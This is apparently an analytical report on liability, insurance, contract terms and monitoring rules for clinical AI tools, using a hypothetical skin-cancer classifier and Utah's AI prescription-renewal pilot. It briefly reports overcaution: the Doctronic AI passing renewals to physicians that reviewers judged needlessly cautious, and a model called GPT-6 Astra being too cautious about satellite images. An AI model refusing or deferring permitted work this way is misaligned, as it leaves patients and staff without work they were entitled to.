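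A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its instructions and labelling. Under the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. Under the same recitals, a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

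Suppose a nurse at a clinic in the EU records a toenail lesion as "foot", and the tool classes it as benign when it is a melanoma. The vendor's test had shown that the tool does badly on nails, and the vendor could foresee that busy staff would sometimes enter the wrong site. The patient could argue that a safe product would have recognised the nail and declined to assess it. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the vendor might recover part of that sum from the clinic.

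The directive also helps patients prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect until the manufacturer proves otherwise. No contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not protect a developer from a patient's claim under the directive.

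A hospital can legally become the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and puts the modified version into service. Resetting the skin tool's threshold and using it on children might count as such a modification. A hospital that merely uses the tool carelessly is liable under national negligence law instead. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The first directive does not apply to English hospitals, including those using DERM. When their staff are negligent, a state-run scheme normally pays, so NHS hospital doctors have less to fear from a lawsuit than American ones.

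### Insurers

Insurers can limit a policy to the uses that a tool's label allows. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of professional and management cover. Verisk's clauses would not affect the skin tool, because it sorts photographs and does not generate anything, but an exclusion like Berkley's could. Neither exclusion is standard in doctors' malpractice policies.

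An insurer that covers the tool needs to know how often it fails. In the vendor's test, the confidence interval for the tool's miss rate on lighter skin was 1.7% to 4.8%. At £100,000 per missed cancer, the expected cost of letting the tool decide alone is between £1,700 and £4,800 for each cancer it assesses. The test included only 12 cancers on darker skin, so the range for that group is wider, from nothing to about £22,000. A cautious insurer would base its premium on the top of that range or decline to cover the group.

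An insurance policy that covered only the labelled use would push staff to follow the label. But a clinic that wrongly used the tool on a child might then have to pay out of its own funds, and if it couldn't, the child's family would bear the loss. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids most of this problem for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer can limit its liability if the insured person altered the car's software without permission or failed to install a critical update. However, the main exception applies to harm to that person, and other victims are usually still paid.

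### The argument over the FDA's paper

Comments on the FDA's discussion paper turned this into an open dispute in October 2026. Vaidya reports that the provider groups that want developers held accountable argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor the products as well, arguing that outsiders can't easily find flaws in an opaque system.

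The AMA went further in a separate brief that month. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties. Much like Elish, the AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

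In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA would make that organisation and the vendor responsible for any resulting errors.

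Under that proposal, doctors would be protected only when they use the AI for its intended use. A developer could reduce its exposure by writing a very narrow label and tolerating wider use, as Tesla did with Autosteer. Doctors would need software that stops them from accidentally going beyond the intended use.

The AMA represents the physicians it wants to protect, and it also wants AI to support their judgment, not replace it. A doctor who sees the patient, has enough time and makes the final decision should bear some responsibility for it. The case for shielding doctors from liability is much stronger when a hospital orders them to use a tool whose inputs they can't see. Bettelheim gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, made the more modest argument in a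 TechNation interview that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce focuses on how much evidence the FDA should require. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and warns that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the actual danger. It also wants the FDA to weigh both needless referrals to a doctor and failures to refer people who need one. Both points are sensible, but the Chamber would also have the FDA count "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when judging how dangerous an output is. A vendor that names a clinician on the label could then need less evidence before launch, as well as having a better defence afterwards. The FDA should give credit for a reviewer only if tests show that the reviewer catches errors.

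Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk. A year earlier, AdvaMed (2025) asked the White House science office for clear and consistent rules across federal agencies. Less monitoring by developers would leave more of it to hospitals, which hold the records of patients who return with a missed cancer.

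Companies that build the underlying language models would carry little of the burden of proof. The FDA's paper raises the possibility that a model's developer could submit a file describing the model to the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the company selling the device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective. That is reasonable as long as the device maker chooses the task, but the device maker can't fix a weakness in a model that another company trained and may change.

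### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study accident law have a rule that the party that can avoid a harm most cheaply should pay for it, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution. Guido Calabresi set out this rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The providers' claim that developers are best equipped to evaluate their products is an argument of this kind.

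The party that can avoid an error most cheaply should bear its risk, and that party differs from one error to the next. To catch nail lesions that staff record under another body site, the network could have a nurse double-check the site on all 10,000 referrals, which would take 83 hours a year at 30 seconds each. Or the vendor could train software to recognise nails. If that cost £50,000 and the vendor had 100 customers, it would come to £500 per customer, paid once, so the vendor should bear this risk. The network should bear the risk of a long queue of declined cases, since only it can hire dermatologists or stop sending them more work than they can do.

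The same rule helps determine whether a label makes adopters take responsibility or lets developers shed it. A specific limit with test results makes adopters take responsibility. A clinic that has read that the tool missed 6 of 30 nail cancers can't plausibly claim ignorance, and it can prevent the error by not using the tool to check for nail cancer. A vague requirement for human judgment lets developers shed responsibility, because it makes the adopter answer for errors that the developer could have found more cheaply.

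A court or a buyer can check a safeguard against the vendor's advertising, and should give it no weight if the advertised benefit depends on skipping it. The skin tool's vendor, for example, promises to cut dermatologists' time to 1 minute per referral. If the tool's label also required a full 8-minute review of each result, the network could get the promised saving only by ignoring the label. The Florida jury that held Tesla partly responsible for the Autopilot crash heard a related argument, that the company had encouraged drivers to trust the system more than its manual did.

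Digital Diagnostics has said that it accepts liability for the performance of LumineticsCore, its eye-screening device with the unusually specific label, and carries malpractice insurance. A developer that pays for mistakes within the permitted use has good reason to define that use precisely and to build the product so that staff can't easily go beyond it.

### Terms for the contract

The network and the vendor could divide the risk as follows:

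- **The vendor answers for what the tool decides alone within the permitted use**, and carries insurance for it. If the tool misses 13 or more of the 150 cancers it handles in a year, the vendor also refunds its fee. A tool exactly at the 95% floor would do that badly by chance in about 4% of years, and one that finds only 90% in about three-quarters of them.
- **Whoever can change a setting answers for the change.** If the network lowers the threshold without the vendor's approval, it takes over the vendor's liability for the extra errors. If the vendor releases an update without retesting it, the vendor keeps that liability.
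- **The network answers for its gates and its queues.** This covers children whom its booking system sends to the tool and cancers that grow while a declined case waits.
- **A dermatologist answers for her own review only if she had the time and information to do it.** The network sets a minimum time per lesion, shows her the tool's results for that group, and pays any damages if it failed to provide either.
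- **Neither side can use indemnification to pass back a risk that it controls.** The vendor must disclose every known failure by group, and the network must report every missed cancer it discovers.
- **The network compensates an injured patient first and recovers the vendor's share afterwards.** The patient shouldn't have to work out whether a threshold, a camera or a nurse caused the error.

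## Widening, narrowing and withdrawing the permitted use

The network based its limits on one vendor's test of one software version. Patients, cameras and software will change, so the network needs rules for when it may expand the tool's use and when it must restrict it.

### Learning about patients the tool doesn't serve

A tool that is never used on a group produces no results for that group. In three years of use, the skin tool would read photographs of about 450 cancers in adults with lighter skin and none in children. If the vendor trained the next version on those photographs, the tool would improve for the patients it already serves, and the gap between them and the excluded patients would widen.

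Lenders have a worse form of this problem. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so some lenders approve a few applicants they would normally reject, just to learn from them. A hospital doesn't have to take that risk, because a child the tool isn't used on still gets a diagnosis from a dermatologist. The network can get the tool's missing answer by running it on the child's photograph, if someone took and kept one. Diagnoses are scarcer for the patients the tool does serve, because nobody takes a biopsy of a lesion it has cleared.

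The safest way to gather the missing evidence is silent running, or shadow deployment, with the tool's answers hidden from clinicians. Kadoury and colleagues require this of every model on their hospital platform before clinicians see its results. Xu and colleagues would also use the silent period to record which safety gates were triggered and how often the software disagreed with the clinician. Silent running can't show how people will respond to the tool's answers. Also, a cancer that both the tool and the dermatologist missed would be counted as a success unless somebody followed up with the patient.

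In supervised first cases, the tool's answer is visible but a clinician must approve it. The network already does this for adults with darker skin. The tool caught 12 out of 12 cancers in the vendor's data for this group, which needs 59 out of 59 to pass. At 30 cancers a year, the remaining 47 would take about 19 months, if the tool missed none and the vendor didn't change it. The dermatologist should record her own opinion before she sees the tool's answer. Otherwise her agreement is weak evidence that the tool was right.

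Rare cases need targeted collection. This network would take more than a century to collect the 59 cancers in children, while 100 networks of its size would take about 14 months. Using hospital archives would be faster still, but old photographs of confirmed cancers can only show how many cancers the tool finds, not how many healthy children it would wrongly flag. The photographs may also come from cameras no longer in use.

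### How drug makers came to study children

Drug regulators spent decades on the same problem. In the 1960s the American paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans" because drug labels often said that nobody had established the drug's safety in children. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway and guessed the dose. Companies had little reason to run paediatric trials, since children were a small market and doctors were already treating them with the adult product.

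In 1997 Congress gave companies six more months of protection from generic competition for a drug if they completed the paediatric studies the FDA had asked for. The extension also covered the drug's sales to adults, and companies got it even if the studies showed that the drug did not work in children. The FDA tried to require paediatric studies in 1998, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that the agency lacked the authority. Congress gave it that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. Since then, a company seeking approval for a new drug or a new use has had to study it in children with the same condition, unless the FDA waives or postpones the study.

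The reward worked. *Impact of Pediatric Exclusivity on Drug Labeling and Demonstrations of Efficacy* (Wharton et al., 2014) counted 189 products that earned the extra months between 1998 and 2012. Of these, 173 got new paediatric information on their labels, and 108 got a new or wider indication for children. For many of the others, the trials had failed to show a benefit. The label "not established" had covered both drugs that worked in children and drugs that didn't, and only testing could separate them. Some studies also corrected the dose, finding, for example, that children under five need more of the epilepsy drug gabapentin for their weight than older children.

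*Pediatric Information in Drug Product Labeling* (Sachs et al., 2012) reports that the share of drugs with adequate paediatric information on the label rose from 22% in 1975 to 46% in 2009. But more than half still lacked it 12 years after the reward began.

The reward was expensive. Li and colleagues (2007) estimated that, across nine drugs, the median net gain to the company was $134 million, which patients and insurers paid for because generics arrived later. The requirement cost the public less, but companies were slow to complete the studies. Hwang and colleagues (2019) followed 222 required studies of drugs approved between 2007 and 2014, and found that companies had completed only about a third after a typical follow-up of nearly seven years. A promise to study an excluded group later, like the one the skin tool's vendor might make, should therefore carry a penalty for lateness.

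AI devices today look much like drugs did in 1975. Brewster and colleagues reported in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2025 that about 17% of FDA-authorised AI devices were labelled for use in children. This figure and the 1975 figure for drugs measure different things, because a device label can include children even if the maker tested the device on very few of them. Some devices, such as mammogram-reading software, also have no use in children.

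The laws that changed drug labels don't cover devices. A separate 2007 law makes some device applicants describe the children who have the condition their device is meant for, but it doesn't require trials or apply to the less strict route most AI devices take to market. Six months of extra protection would be worth little to a software company, because its rivals can write their own product at any time. A large buyer such as the NHS could offer a better reward by paying more per referral once a vendor has published a proper study in children, whatever the result.

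### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is widening an AI's permitted use in stages. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived the rules that would have prevented this, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

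The permitted use is set by an allowlist of drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, which had 192 entries according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the signed contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance. The exact list matters because summaries of it can mislead. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the programme excludes pain management drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen and naproxen.

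The contract sets out three phases. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills are poor evidence of how well the system renews blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

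Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of those hand-overs were too cautious.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a symptom it had failed to ask about. State of Utah's *Healthcare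 AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

The number of cases is small. Nonalgorithmic cites records obtained by local journalists showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. If only completed renewals count towards the reviews, at most two groups of drugs can have reached 250 reviews. Even 250 reviews without a mistake would reveal little about rare harm, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in them.

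The contract also lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. The state did set pass marks for Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment because patients can otherwise stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase but not for the later ones,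 when the AI will act before anyone checks. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected specifically to removing that prior check. The state and the board have since formed a working group.

The benefits are also unproven. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

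In October the state nevertheless approved three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, more refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually run without human review. Choosing a first treatment is a different task from renewing an old one, so Doctronic's results are not evidence for the acne tool. The state does at least require that tool to start under review by two physicians, who must approve every prescription until they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and it has missed no exclusion, such as pregnancy, in any patient.

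### When to narrow or suspend a use

A use that passed its test can still go wrong later, and the network has to notice which group is affected. Missed cancers are the most direct signal. Suppose the network suspends the tool for a group if the tool misses five or more in any batch of 50 cancers. A tool that finds 97% of cancers would miss that many in about 2% of batches, one that finds 90% in 57%, and one that finds 80% in 98%. In adults with lighter skin, a batch takes about four months to collect.

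The count arrives late, though, because the network usually learns of a missed cancer only when the patient returns. Checking a random sample doesn't help much, because dermatologists who re-examined 10% of the lesions the tool had cleared would find a missed cancer only about once every two years.

Faster signals, such as the share of lesions the tool flags, are less informative. If the tool flags 30% of benign lesions and 97% of cancers, it flags about 32% of all lesions. With roughly 500 lesions a month, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than six percentage points, so a larger change suggests a faulty camera or a new kind of patient. But if the tool's sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, the share would fall by less than 0.2 points. The network needs both the faster and slower signals because each can miss problems that the other would reveal.

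Clinicians' opinions are a third source. At the Montreal Heart Institute, Kadoury and colleagues collected 638 ratings of AI reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% were positive. The ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, and clinicians tended to look at flagged and disputed ones, so the 78.1% is not an estimate of accuracy. The 41 complaints about a missed finding are more useful, because someone can investigate each one.

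The network could write its triggers down like this.

| Signal, counted separately for each group | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | Five or more in a batch of 50 | A dermatologist reviews every result in that group |
| Share of lesions flagged | Moves by more than six points in a month | Silent running until staff find the cause |
| Software, settings or camera | Any change | Silent running until the new combination passes its test |
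| Serious harm traced to the tool | One case | The tool stops for everyone while staff investigate |

The last rule resembles Utah's for the acne and pelvic floor pilots, where a severe adverse event returns the whole platform to full physician review. Kadoury and colleagues are gentler: when a model's results for a group fall below its limits, the model goes back to silent running, and the hospital returns to the previous version only if the problem persists.

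Narrowing should require less proof than widening, because missing cancers with a bad tool is worse than taking up dermatologists' time by suspending a good one. A tool exactly at the 95% floor would trigger the first rule in about one batch in ten, so the network will sometimes suspend a tool that is good enough. To regain the permitted use, the vendor should have to pass the original test again on new cases.

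The network can suspend the tool only if somebody else can do the work. Stopping it altogether would give the dermatologists about 58 more hours of reading a month. A network that had already cut those hours would be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the warning.

### Updates and change control plans

A new version can be better on average but worse for some patients. Suppose an update finds 390 of the 400 test cancers in adults with lighter skin, two more than the old version. It might find nine that the old version missed but miss seven that the old version found. If all seven were photographed with the same camera, the clinic that uses that camera now has a worse tool. The vendor should therefore report which cases changed as well as the new total.

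Xu and colleagues would treat any change to a model, its prompt, its reference material or its rules as a new version, and would check every other tool that depends on it. Doctronic's pilot shows why. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers had found it overcautious. The unnecessary hand-overs made up about 9% of all cases, so the change could be useful. But the agreement rates were measured at the old setting, and the contract doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update.

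Device makers in the United States can get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the document that describes the changes is called a predetermined change control plan. It has three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- the method for making and testing it, including the result it must reach
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release an update that follows it without a new application. The maker cannot release an update that fails its test. For the skin tool, a plan might cover retraining on photographs from a new camera and require the retrained tool to meet the 95% floor for each permitted group. It would probably not cover removing the dermatologist's review for patients with darker skin, because that would change what the tool is for.

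These plans suit a maker that controls its own model. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's language model can't describe a change the supplier hasn't announced. It can ask the supplier to keep the old version available, but suppliers eventually retire old models. Lenz adds that American quality rules require makers to re-verify a device when they change its design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA is considering repeated benchmarking for this reason.

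A plan could instead fix the test and allow the model to change. The chatbot's maker would commit to a set of test cases, a minimum level of performance for each group and a trial with real users, and any new model would have to pass before it replaced the old one. If the new model failed for one group, the maker would withdraw the product from that group. This works only if the maker has enough notice to run the test before the old model becomes unavailable.

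### Whether fast progress makes limits temporary

AI models are improving so quickly that many of today's limits may soon look outdated. The best score on Artificial Analysis's factual benchmark rose from near zero to 54 in less than a year. Someone could reasonably argue that careful testing of each group is therefore wasted effort. If a vendor releases a new version every six months, a two-year study of patients with darker skin will end with results for a tool that is four versions old.

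That is a good argument against treating a limit as permanent, and against studies whose results apply to only one version, but it doesn't justify dropping a limit before the new version has passed testing. A higher average score doesn't show which group improved, and newer models can be worse in some ways. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was too cautious about satellite images.

Once the network has photographs and confirmed diagnoses for 59 cancers on darker skin, it can reuse them to test every later version, provided that it keeps them from the vendor and adds new ones each year. But testing many versions, like testing many groups, gives weak ones more chances to pass by luck. If ten successive versions were all just below the floor and each faced a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be 40%. A version that passes after several earlier ones have failed should therefore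 have to pass a second time.

Chatbots are harder to retest, because a stored conversation can't show what a patient would have said to a different model. Each major version has to be tested in new conversations with real people, which takes longer and costs more than running stored photographs through an updated image model. A developer that releases versions faster than it can run those trials should keep the older, tested version in medical use.

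Skin cancer is rare in children, so test cases accumulate slowly however good the model is. A future version might well read children's skin as accurately as adults', but a hospital could show this only if someone had started saving cases years earlier.
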